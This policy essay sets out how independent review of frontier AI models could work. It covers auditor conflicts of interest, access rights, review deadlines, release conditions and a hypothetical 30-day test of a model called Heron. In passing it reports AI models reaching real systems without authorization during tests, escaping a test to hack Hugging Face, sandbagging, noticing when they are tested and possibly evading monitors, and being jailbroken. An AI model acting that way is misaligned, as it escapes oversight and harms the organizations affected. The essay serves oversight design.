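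In practice, factories could shop for a lenient auditor. Auditors and factories told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. A proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so auditors charging the lower price could not have been taking all the required measurements.

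The economists worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants in the industrial regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, and randomly placed about half under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The rest kept choosing and paying their auditors.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

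Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system. For particles in chimney smoke, the auditors had reported 7 percent of plants above the legal limit, but the checks found 59 percent above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. Many of the invented readings were just below the limit, low enough for the plant to pass but high enough to look plausible.

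Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement was not simply due to better firms joining the program.

The factories responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure that lets researchers combine different pollutants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28 percent. It came mainly from cleaner wastewater at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator seldom threatened to close plants that were slightly over a limit, but used its harshest penalties in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times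 the limit.

The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it cannot show how much each rule contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize its timing. They also followed the plants for only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and back-checkers might eventually collude. The researchers roughly estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

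The central pool held money raised for the study, so the experiment did not test whether factories would pay into one. Gujarat has since tried a similar arrangement, in which factories pay a fixed price for the audit. In 2015 it adopted random assignment of auditors across the state, using software so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. The regulator also has the auditors' work double-checked, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. India's 2025 national rules also assign auditors at random, and bar them from projects on which they have worked as consultants (Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*).

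### What AI testing could copy

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms, while frontier AI has a handful of developers and few outsiders able to test their models. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants private assessors to help the government eventually, but its blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, acknowledges that no healthy market for them exists yet.

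The central pool would be the easiest part to copy, because it works as well with two testers as with forty. Developers would pay a levy into a fund, which would pay the tester the same fee whatever the result. The fee would have to cover the cost of the work, including computing power, or testers would have the same reason to cut corners as Gujarat's auditors had.

Random assignment is less effective in a small market. Suppose only three firms can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and one of them has advised the developer. That leaves two firms to draw from, and each can expect to be assigned the same developer again soon. Even so, the developer could not reward the more lenient firm with a contract, and a minister could not send the harshest tester to a company the government disliked. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning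 a client's business is expensive. That would suit AI testing, since testers need time to understand a developer's systems.

Back-checking one model in five would achieve little when a developer releases only a few models a year. A second team could instead repeat part of the testing on every model. CAISI could check private testers' work this way, and the British institute could check CAISI's.

Gujarat's accuracy bonus is the hardest part to apply to AI testing. A wastewater sample has a true pollutant concentration, so two laboratories should roughly agree on it. But if one team gets Heron into the copy of the hospital network in 4 of 20 attempts and another succeeds in 7, both may be honest, since the difference could come from luck or better prompts. Paying testers to match each other would discourage them from trying unusual attacks. It would make more sense to pay a bonus for finding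 a serious weakness that the other team missed but can then reproduce.

Who pays for the review and who chooses the testers would matter little if nobody acted on the results. Gujarat's dirtiest factories cut their pollution because the regulator could close them if auditors reported it honestly.

### Assessors that developers hire

Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would choose a licensed IVO and negotiate the fee with it, which is close to Gujarat's old system. The White House Accord uses the same arrangement for its outside auditors.

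The bill would use licensing to control the resulting conflicts. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Under Secretary for AI Security would have 180 days to write rules on conflicts of interest. IVOs would have to report their funding sources and check their staff and leaders for ties to the AI industry. The Under Secretary could license only applicants that had shown their independence from the industry, and would have to revoke the license of any that lost that independence.

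An IVO could also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives IVOs a good reason to be strict, but a mistake may not come to light until it causes a disaster. The Under Secretary could find mistakes earlier by ordering extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings. These would resemble Gujarat's back-checks if a different IVO did the work and the Under Secretary chose the cases at random, but the bill requires neither.

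The bill requires a separate yearly audit of whether a developer follows its safety framework. For that audit, it bans payments that depend on the result and bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other. It does not repeat these bans for IVOs, though the Under Secretary could add them by regulation.

Even with a fixed fee, an IVO would worry about its next contract. An IVO reviewing Heron could keep its client without lying, by reporting the four successful attacks accurately and then concluding that they prove little because most hospitals have better monitoring. The developer could hire that IVO again, or replace a stricter one that had recommended a delay.

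Every year the Government Accountability Office would report to Congress on how many IVOs existed, whether they could meet demand and what threatened their independence from the industry. It might discover that an IVO earned most of its income from one developer. But it would be studying the market as a whole, and Congress would have to pass a law to fix any problems it found.

Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill makes licensed IVOs immune from claims over a catastrophe unless they committed willful misconduct. One argument for this immunity is that a single claim could bankrupt a small firm, so few would enter the market without protection. ARI would allow some protection while the government examines the same risks itself, but would reduce it once public safety depended mainly on the private assessors. That seems right, because developers can replace assessors for being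 strict, and assessors should at least face the risk of a lawsuit if they do careless work.

ARI's own plan is closer to Gujarat's new system. The government would do all the examinations at first and always keep a share of them. If enough qualified IVOs emerged, a developer would eventually choose one for each type of risk and the government would assign a second. Markedly different conclusions would lead to further scrutiny. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and IVOs would rotate between clients.

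The plan would also cap the share of an IVO's income that could come from one developer. In a small market the cap would have to be loose, since an IVO with two clients must earn at least half its income from one of them. The plan's other weakness is that officials would choose the second assessor, and a minister could pressure them to pick a particular one. Choosing the assessor by random draw would prevent this at almost no cost.

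### Credit ratings and industry funding

A body modeled on FINRA would collect money from the whole industry, so no developer would hire its own reviewer. Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, still worry about conflicts of interest. They consider credit-rating agencies the closest parallel to companies that fund their own evaluators.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that turned mortgages into securities paid agencies to rate the securities. A high rating made them easier to sell, and a bank that disliked an agency's standards could take its next deal to another agency. Many securities with top ratings later lost much of their value.

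Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that link errors in credit ratings to the rating agencies' business interests. In one, an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that rated them for clients. The other compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake. Concern for reputation did not prevent these problems, even though three well-known agencies dominated the market. It would therefore not necessarily keep a small group of well-known AI assessors honest.

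The comparison with rating agencies fits IVOs better than a FINRA-style body, because a developer could not switch to another national review board as a bank could switch to another rating agency. Collective funding is more likely to weaken a board gradually. FINRA gives public members more seats than industry members, but Nguyen and colleagues describe a concern about "composition drift", in which the public members' interests change and the board moves away from public priorities.

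The proposal would separate three jobs and fund them differently. Only money from outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define what counts as safe and properly tested. Developers would fund the shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. One suggested pairing is RAND, a research organization that can handle classified work, and a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

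This puts industry money where it can do the least harm. A company gains little by helping to pay for testing software that every evaluator also uses on its rivals, but it can make its own model pass if it influences the definition of "safe". The plan is less clear about who would pay the evaluators. It calls for multiyear financial commitments from developers, so some of the money might still come from them. Federal funding would restore the minister's influence, and RAND already depends heavily on government contracts.

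The plan would also tie developers' funding to evaluators' access, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. The Associated Press notes that developers can currently limit what private evaluators see or stop using them altogether. Even respected evaluators depend on the companies to some extent. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, receives computing credits from the labs it works with. Hatheway proposes a mix of government and philanthropic money, so that no single funder has too much influence. That would help, provided the donors do not own large stakes in AI companies.

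### Testers' past and future jobs

Hatheway reports that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into industry, so many of the people best able to test a frontier model will have worked for a company that builds one. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, came from OpenAI. Banning former industry employees would exclude much of the talent a review body needs.

It would have been fair for the White House to worry about Burns overseeing tests of models from Anthropic, his former employer. But he could have recused himself from Anthropic's cases and worked on other developers' cases. A published rule that applied to former employees of every developer would also show whether officials objected to the conflict of interest or to Anthropic.

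Future jobs are harder to regulate because a tester may not have one in mind yet. Someone who hopes to join OpenAI next year has a reason to go easy on its model now. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wants CAISI to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop. He said they could easily earn more in the private sector. Short tours would bring in people who would not take a permanent government job, but most would then return to the industry they had reviewed.

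Nguyen and colleagues propose making evaluation a profession, with stable careers, stricter conflict-of-interest rules and scholarships for students who agree to serve. This would take years to produce experienced testers. In the meantime, a review body could bar its staff from joining a developer for a year after evaluating one of that developer's models. Staff would need to be paid during the ban, because in this field it could rule out most of their likely employers.

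Companies may also lend staff and equipment. A developer's engineers know its model best and can help outsiders run it properly, but they should not help judge the results. After the Fable shutdown, Anthropic promised to donate computing power to the government. If a review body cannot run its tests without such donations, a developer can punish a harsh report by ending them.

### The case for private assessors

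Private assessors have advantages over a government office. Frontier models come out every few months, while agencies can take years to make a decision, as Sexton points out. Private firms can also offer salaries closer to what developers pay, which should help them hire good testers. A president has less power over these firms because Congress does not fund them. After the Fable directive and Burns's removal, developers have good reason to value that independence.

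ARI gives a different reason for using private firms. It thinks the government can build enough expertise but probably cannot continuously examine every developer and risk as the number of models grows, and that private firms could handle the extra volume.

None of these advantages depends on letting developers choose and pay their assessors. A private firm can work just as fast, and pay its testers just as well, if it is assigned at random and paid from a central fund. Gujarat's auditors remained private businesses throughout the experiment, and more of them volunteered for the new system than it could use.

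Developers have one good argument for choosing their own assessors. An assigned firm might be slow, careless with secrets or already working for a rival, and the developer would be unable to replace it. A review body could address this concern by setting deadlines for assessors and letting the developer reject a firm for a specific, documented reason. A neutral official should rule on each objection, because a developer that could reject firms freely would in effect choose its own assessor.

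## What triggers a review and what the body can demand to see

Even an honest, well-funded review body can do little if a dangerous model never reaches it, or if the developer chooses which files it may read. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's size would largely determine how closely outsiders examine its models. The bill would give licensed assessors strong rights to see a very large developer's records, but no power to delay a release while they wait for those records.

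### Compute, money and capability

Frontier AI laws usually use training compute as their first criterion for covering a model because developers plan the figure before training begins. Officials can later check it against chip and electricity records. Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but it allows a law to cover a model before anyone has tested it.

The table shows the tiers in the U.S. House of Representatives bill. The amounts cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

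| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; send the government summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire an IVO for continuing assessment |

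A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending test to enter a tier. A start-up that had spent $9 billion on AI but earned only $40 million would stay at the bottom, with no safety framework, auditor or IVO, however dangerous its model. The revenue test presumably exists to spare companies that cannot afford the paperwork, but a company with $9 billion to spend can afford it, so spending alone would be a better test.

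The Under Secretary for AI Security could raise all these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The bill directs the Under Secretary to take account of more efficient algorithms and chips, which is odd, because better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If developers could get the same abilities from a third of the computing power each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. It would then fall outside the bill, and only Congress could bring it back in.

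A power to raise thresholds also lets politicians do favors. The Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, and could press for a spending threshold just above what a friendly company spends. The bill makes this slow and fairly visible, because the Under Secretary would have to take public comments and wait at least 180 days before a new threshold applied. The new threshold would also still have to cover developers whose work presents catastrophic risk. A power to lower thresholds could also be abused to catch a small company that had annoyed the president, but the same procedure would limit this.

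The EU's AI Act is more flexible. The European Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold, and can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities match those of models above it.

A trigger based on capability tracks the danger more closely. The June executive order uses one, since the NSA's director decides how well a model must hack to be covered. But someone has to test the model first to learn whether it meets the threshold, and this is usually the developer. A model may also sandbag, or deliberately do worse on a test than it could. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but lists as a limitation that they may have more than the company believes.

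The two triggers work better together. Compute could flag a model to the review body, and a short government test could then determine whether it needs a full review. The body, rather than a minister, would also need a power like the Commission's to call in smaller models.

Thresholds also affect what a government can learn. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's frontier AI law as a way to generate evidence, in which companies disclose how they manage risk and officials check the disclosures. A company below the threshold discloses nothing, so officials who set the threshold too high may never see evidence that it is too high.

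### Changes to a released model

A developer can change a model considerably after its first review. The FRONTIER Act therefore requires a new public report when a developer makes a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The Act's examples include adding a feature and giving customers a new way to fine-tune the model.

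This definition is partly circular, because a change needs an assessment if it is the kind of change that needs one. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write clearer criteria. Day to day, the developer would initially judge whether a change needs an assessment, using a process described in its own safety framework.

The definition also concerns how a model is deployed more than what it can do. A developer could retrain Heron to be much better at hacking and serve it to the same customers in the same way. The developer could then argue that its deployment hadn't changed, unless the retrained version counted as a new model.

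Like the mining company that describes one mine as two, a developer could also avoid review by releasing ten updates, none of them substantial, that together make Heron far more capable. The review body could prevent this by comparing each update with the last version it reviewed instead of the version immediately before it.

### Internal use

If release triggers the review, nobody outside the developer reviews a model during the months when only the developer has it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Dario Amodei has written that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but made them generally available only in June. Amodei presents the delay as a costly safety measure, and it did give defenders time to repair their systems. But a review triggered by general release would have started four months after Anthropic had the models.

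Some models are never released. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, which the company considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

An unreleased model can still do harm if thieves steal its weights or it evades supervision inside the company. It can also speed up work on its successors, which leaves reviewers less time to prepare for them. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* People are poor judges of their own productivity, so the true figure may be much lower. But METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving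 about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer's safety framework to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally. The company would also normally send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks of internal use every three months. For very large developers, the IVO's assessments would cover internal use as fully as release.

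This goes further than some companies' own rules. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticized Anthropic for adopting a compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal use, a choice that Amodei defended as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic does review models before its staff use them, but the process is voluntary and the company can change it at any time.

The bill's weakness is that a developer would not have to tell anyone before it started using a new model, and an IVO could go six months between reports. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, so a six-monthly report could arrive after the model it described had been replaced twice. The bill does require an IVO to report within seven days of concluding that new abilities have overturned an earlier finding, but the IVO can only reach that conclusion if it knows the new model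 exists. A duty to notify the review body before staff begin using a more capable model would close most of the gap.

The body could not give each of these models a full review, because developers train many versions that they soon discard. In its June progress report, METR (2026) considered regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessing a single model at its public release. Such assessments are already possible when companies agree. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined the risk from AI agents working inside these companies.

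### What reviewers need to see

To see how well a model's safeguards work, testers need the version that customers will use. They also need a version without safeguards, which shows what an attacker could do after getting around them or stealing the weights. Leaving the safeguards off is standard in hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

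The same assessment is good evidence that reviewers need raw records as well as summaries. In July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude, during hacking tests, had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, before METR had finished its work, Anthropic staff were gathering transcripts METR had requested when they realized that the search had missed some. These contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

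Records can also show that a safeguard is not running. Anthropic's filters against bioweapon requests were off for eleven months in 133 million exchanges with contractors, The Next Web reports. Anthropic disclosed this itself, but a reviewer who had read only its written policy would have had no reason to suspect it.

Reviewers also need to speak to staff in private. An engineer may know which test the team dropped after a bad result, or which warning a manager ignored, and neither is likely to be in a report written for outsiders.

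Today, outside reviewers get only what the developer agrees to give them. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. In October, three METR researchers reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, using only the internal version of that report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes this work as "relatively lightweight". The researchers could judge whether the company's argument was coherent, but had little way to check whether the evidence behind it was complete.

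Anthropic has since offered much more access. On 15 October it said that six METR employees now had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. METR is the only reviewer in the highest of three access tiers. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest, where reviewers investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* notes that Anthropic compared METR to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Unlike those banks, however, Anthropic chose its reviewer and could presumably end the arrangement.

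The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs a right to access, at least when they review very large developers. An IVO could request unredacted materials, records, systems and staff, along with anything else "reasonably necessary" for its assessment. The developer could impose only narrow security rules to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The Act would put no category of information off limits in advance, so an IVO could ask about a model's design if it had a good reason. The IVO would have to describe any important limits on its access in its report.

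A developer that refused would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. The IVO could not impose the penalty itself. The U.S. attorney general, whom the president appoints, would have to go to court, so an administration that wanted a quick release could choose not to sue. The bill partly guards against this by also letting state attorneys general sue, once they have opted in to receive the reports.

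The right of access needs limits. After the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, a developer might reasonably fear that officials would use a safety review to collect trade secrets or identify its customers. The law should let the review body use what it sees only for the review, and the body should log every request. A court or legislative committee could then check whether someone outside the body had asked for the information.

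### Asking for more and stopping the clock

A developer can defeat a right of access by answering requests slowly. Under the American AI Security Act, for example, it could hand over its most worrying test logs on the 29th day and release the model once the government's deadline passed, even if officials were still reading the logs.

Letting the reviewer stop the clock prevents this. When the reviewer requests missing information in writing, the days until the answer arrives do not count toward the deadline. The European Medicines Agency has up to 210 days to evaluate most new medicines, excluding the time companies take to answer its questions. Australia's environmental law also lets the clock stop while the minister waits for information from a project's proponent. This gives the company a reason to answer quickly, since any delay postpones its own approval.

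The FRONTIER Act contains no such power because it sets no review period to pause. A developer could release a model while its IVO was still waiting for documents. The IVO could report the obstruction, but the model would already be public.

Stopping the clock also gives the government an easy way to hold back a company it dislikes. An official who could not lawfully refuse a model could keep asking questions until a rival had released its own. Some reviews do need more information, so the official could publish that as the reason every time.

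The body should therefore have to make one combined request in the first half of the review and explain which risk each item concerns. It should be able to request more later only if new facts emerge. The law could also cap the total pause at, say, 30 days. If the developer had not answered by then, the body would decide on the evidence it had, and could treat the missing answer as a reason to restrict the model. Without that last rule, a developer with something to hide could wait out the pause.

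### Weighing benefits, fixed limits and safety cases

Once the body has the evidence, someone has to compare it with a legal test. The choice of test can matter more than the evidence, as invented figures for Heron show.

Suppose reviewers expect Heron to bring $40 billion in benefits in its first year, mostly through cheaper software and faster research. They also see a 2 percent chance that criminals will use it to shut down hospitals across the country, which would cause $200 billion in damage, counting the value of lives lost. The expected damage is 2 percent of $200 billion, or $4 billion.

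The FRONTIER Act's test weighs expected benefits against catastrophic risk. Heron easily passes, with $40 billion in expected benefits and $4 billion in expected damage. It would pass even if the chance of disaster were 19 percent, because the expected damage would be $38 billion.

A fixed limit gives the opposite result. If the law limited the yearly chance of such a disaster to 1 in 1,000, Heron's risk would be 20 times the limit, and its benefits would make no difference. Australia's rule against "unacceptable impacts" works this way, unless the minister uses the national interest override.

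The argument for weighing benefits is that people also die if a review body refuses a model that would have helped cure a disease, and a fixed limit doesn't count those deaths. But the developer knows the most about the benefits and has a strong incentive to exaggerate them, and the people who benefit may not be the people harmed, such as patients whose hospital shuts down.

The bill's test also doesn't include a comparison with safer ways to release the model. Suppose that limiting Heron to security teams for 90 days would delay $1 billion in benefits but reduce the expected damage by $3 billion. The limit would leave the public $2 billion better off, but the developer would not have to accept it because Heron already passes the test.

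Developers often argue that a dangerous ability adds little risk if other models already have it, as Anthropic did about Fable's jailbreak. The bill allows this argument only in part. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form, but only if the source is something other than an AI model. This limit is sensible because otherwise one careless release would lower the standard for every later model.

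Fixed limits are hard to apply because nobody can measure a 1 in 1,000 chance of something that has never happened. Legislators would have to limit something testers can count, such as how often a model without safeguards breaks into a standard hospital network. Even this takes a lot of testing. If a model fails in all 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Testers would need about 300 attempts without a success to show that the rate is below 1 percent.

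A safety case puts the burden of proof on the company. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. For Heron, the developer would have to prove that the risk was below the limit, and reviewers could refuse the release because of gaps in the proof, even if they had found nothing dangerous themselves.

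Anthropic's August report has a similar structure. It makes eight claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and supports several of them with narrower claims. Outside reviewers have not found such arguments convincing enough. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

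METR's October review shows how much the burden of proof matters. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough, rather than that the safeguards or training worked well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

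These models would probably pass if the law relied on the reviewers' best estimate, but would probably fail if it required the developer to prove they were safe. A strict safety-case rule could therefore keep models off the market that even skeptical reviewers consider fairly safe. But the reviewers were reassured by the models' limited abilities, and that reassurance weakens with each new model. A law could therefore require little proof for models with modest abilities, and a full safety case for any model above a set level of capability before the developer's staff began relying on it.

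### A 30-day review of Heron

The June order and the American AI Security Act both use a 30-day period. Suppose Heron's developer hands the model to the review body on 30 January, 30 days before the planned release on 1 March.

On days 1 and 2, the body checks that the file is complete. It records a digital fingerprint of the weights so that it can later confirm that the released model is the one it tested. It also compares the training compute with the developer's chip records. A competent team can finish these checks quickly.

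Days 3 and 4 go to building a sealed test network. The four Claude incidents happened because an outside testing partner accidentally left a connection to the internet open, although the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation. Britain's AI Security Institute has also reported an incident from its own tests of Mythos 5.

On days 5 and 6, the testers run standard benchmarks. Heron scores 97 percent, and its predecessor scored 96. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for it to show how much better one is than another. Anthropic has the same problem with its best tests of AI research ability, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Harder tests exist, but models catch up with them quickly. METR and the research group Epoch AI built one called MirrorCode, in which AI agents must recreate complex programs without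 seeing the code. Agents can already complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. The body could design a harder test, but probably not in the 24 days that remain.

From day 7 to day 12, the testers have Heron attack the copy of the hospital network 20 times, and it breaks in 4 times. This shows that Heron can break in, but how often it would succeed is much less certain, since the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 6 to 44 percent.

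On day 13, the developer objects that the monitoring software is missing. The testers agree that this could matter and start three weeks of work on a better copy, which will be ready on 4 March, three days after the planned release. A one-time extension would help here, provided the body had to explain in writing how it would use the time. A power to stop the clock would not, because the testers are waiting for their own engineers rather than for the developer.

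From day 14 to day 20, a second team tries to get the safeguarded version to help with an attack. On day 17 it finds a jailbreak. The developer trains a new classifier over the weekend, and by day 20 the jailbreak no longer works. The team has shown that one weakness existed and that the developer fixed it, but it cannot show that there are no others. Fable's testers, for example, missed the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found.

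On days 21 to 25, the body looks for signs that Heron would evade supervision. It puts the model through 100 staged situations in which it could, for example, copy itself or switch off a monitor. Heron behaves well in all of them, but in 30 it writes in its reasoning that this may be a test. The testers can check whether it behaves differently in the other 70, but not whether it recognized some of those as tests too without writing it down. In its August report, Anthropic raises the same concern, that its own models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

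Records of ordinary use are better evidence on this point, since a model is less likely to treat an employee's routine request as a test. The body asks for six months of logs of the developer's staff using the model. These run to millions of pages, so the testers only have time to search for obvious problems and read a small sample.

The body spends days 26 to 30 writing its findings, letting the developer correct factual errors and deciding what to recommend. It has good evidence that Heron is dangerous to a poorly monitored network. It has no direct evidence yet about well-monitored networks, and its only evidence on loss of control is that it has seen no bad signs. It recommends limiting Heron to security teams for 90 days largely because of these gaps. The delay would give the testers time to finish the better copy and read more of the logs.

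More time would not settle every question. METR spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR interviewed employees and had what it called unprecedented access to internal data, but its staff still disagreed about some of the results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too.

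METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Even in November, expert reviewers with extraordinary access could not say for certain whether they had. A 30-day review would be no more likely to settle such a question.

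The deadline would matter less if the body had reviewers stationed at the developer before the review began. They could read logs as staff produced them and learn how the company's monitoring worked and which abilities were improving fastest. They could also have a properly monitored hospital network ready before Heron finished training.

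## Stopping a release, setting conditions and appealing

After a 30-day review, Heron's reviewers recommended that only security teams get the model for the first 90 days. A review body that could only approve or refuse a release would have to let everyone use Heron or withhold it from everyone, including hospitals that want to find weaknesses in their own systems. It therefore needs powers between approval and refusal. It also needs powers it can use after release, because testers miss things.

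### From refusal to suspension

Refusing a release makes sense when no available safeguard can make the model safe enough. Similarly, under Australia's new environmental tests, a company can't make up for an "unacceptable impact" by restoring habitat elsewhere, according to Mondaq's *A Comprehensive Guide To The New Reforms*. It has to redesign the project until the impact falls below the legal limit. A separate test for lesser damage covers only the harm that remains after the company meets its approval conditions. A review body could likewise judge Heron with its safeguards on, provided the developer can keep them on.

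Conditions on a model should be as easy to check as the mine's water limit. For example, the developer might have to block 99 percent of the requests in a secret set of attack prompts and close offending accounts within an hour. Officials could use secret conditions to dictate what a model may say, as the Center for American Progress fears. The law could prevent some of this by requiring officials to name the catastrophic risk that each condition reduces.

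The body could also make staged access a condition of release. Heron might go to hospitals and security firms for 90 days, then to businesses that prove their identity, then to everyone. Each stage needs an end date and a rule for choosing participants. The GPT-5.6 preview had no published end date or selection rule. The first stage could begin during the review. Dellios and colleagues explain that Australia's reforms let a company do preparatory work, such as test drilling, before approval if the damage would be minor and repairable. A trial of Heron at a few hospitals could meet that standard, because the developer could end it at any time.

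Reviewers who find a weakness may prefer a repair to a ban. Under the FRONTIER Act, when an IVO reports that its earlier approval no longer holds, the developer has seven days to describe its fixes. The IVO then has seven days to assess them, and the Under Secretary must have both the description and the assessment within 21 days after the developer receives the report. This timetable is reasonable for a flaw in a company's procedures but slow for a jailbreak that spreads online within hours.

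The body may also need to reopen a decision. Australia's reforms give outsiders 28 business days to ask for a screening decision to be reconsidered, and require substantial new information. The deadline protects investors in projects such as mines, but people may discover what an AI model can do months after its release. An AI law should let the body reopen a decision at any time if there is new evidence about a model's abilities or safeguards, but not merely because a new minister disagrees. Clearances could also expire after a year, so that reviewers would retest old models with newer methods.

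Suspending a model already in use does the most damage because customers have built products on it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would require developers to keep the ability to cut off particular users, reduce a model's computing power, disable one of its abilities or shut it down, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced the bill on 23 July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

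Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop an attack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he said that officials were "far more likely" to misuse it, and that companies might do only what the rules require. His objection is strongest against the power to give orders. The duty to build finer controls is easier to defend, because a company that can only switch a model off for everyone would have to do so even when an order is narrow.

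### Once anyone can download the model

Most of these powers assume that the developer still controls the model. The table shows what changes when the developer publishes the weights.

| Power | Model on the developer's servers | Weights already public |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse release | Keeps the model from outsiders | Too late |
| Set conditions | Developer can enforce them | Users can remove the safeguards |
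| Stage access | Developer can admit users in groups | No longer possible |
| Require a fix | Every user gets it | Old copies stay unfixed |
| Reopen the decision | Body can restrict use again | Affects only later versions and new downloads from the developer |
| Suspend | Access can end within hours | Existing copies keep running |

Neither bill solves the problem of copies that people have already downloaded. The Kill Switch Act covers a company only if it operates the system and offers it as a hosted service. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would extend to modified versions of a model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. A stranger who downloaded Heron last month and runs it on a private server would probably be outside the order.

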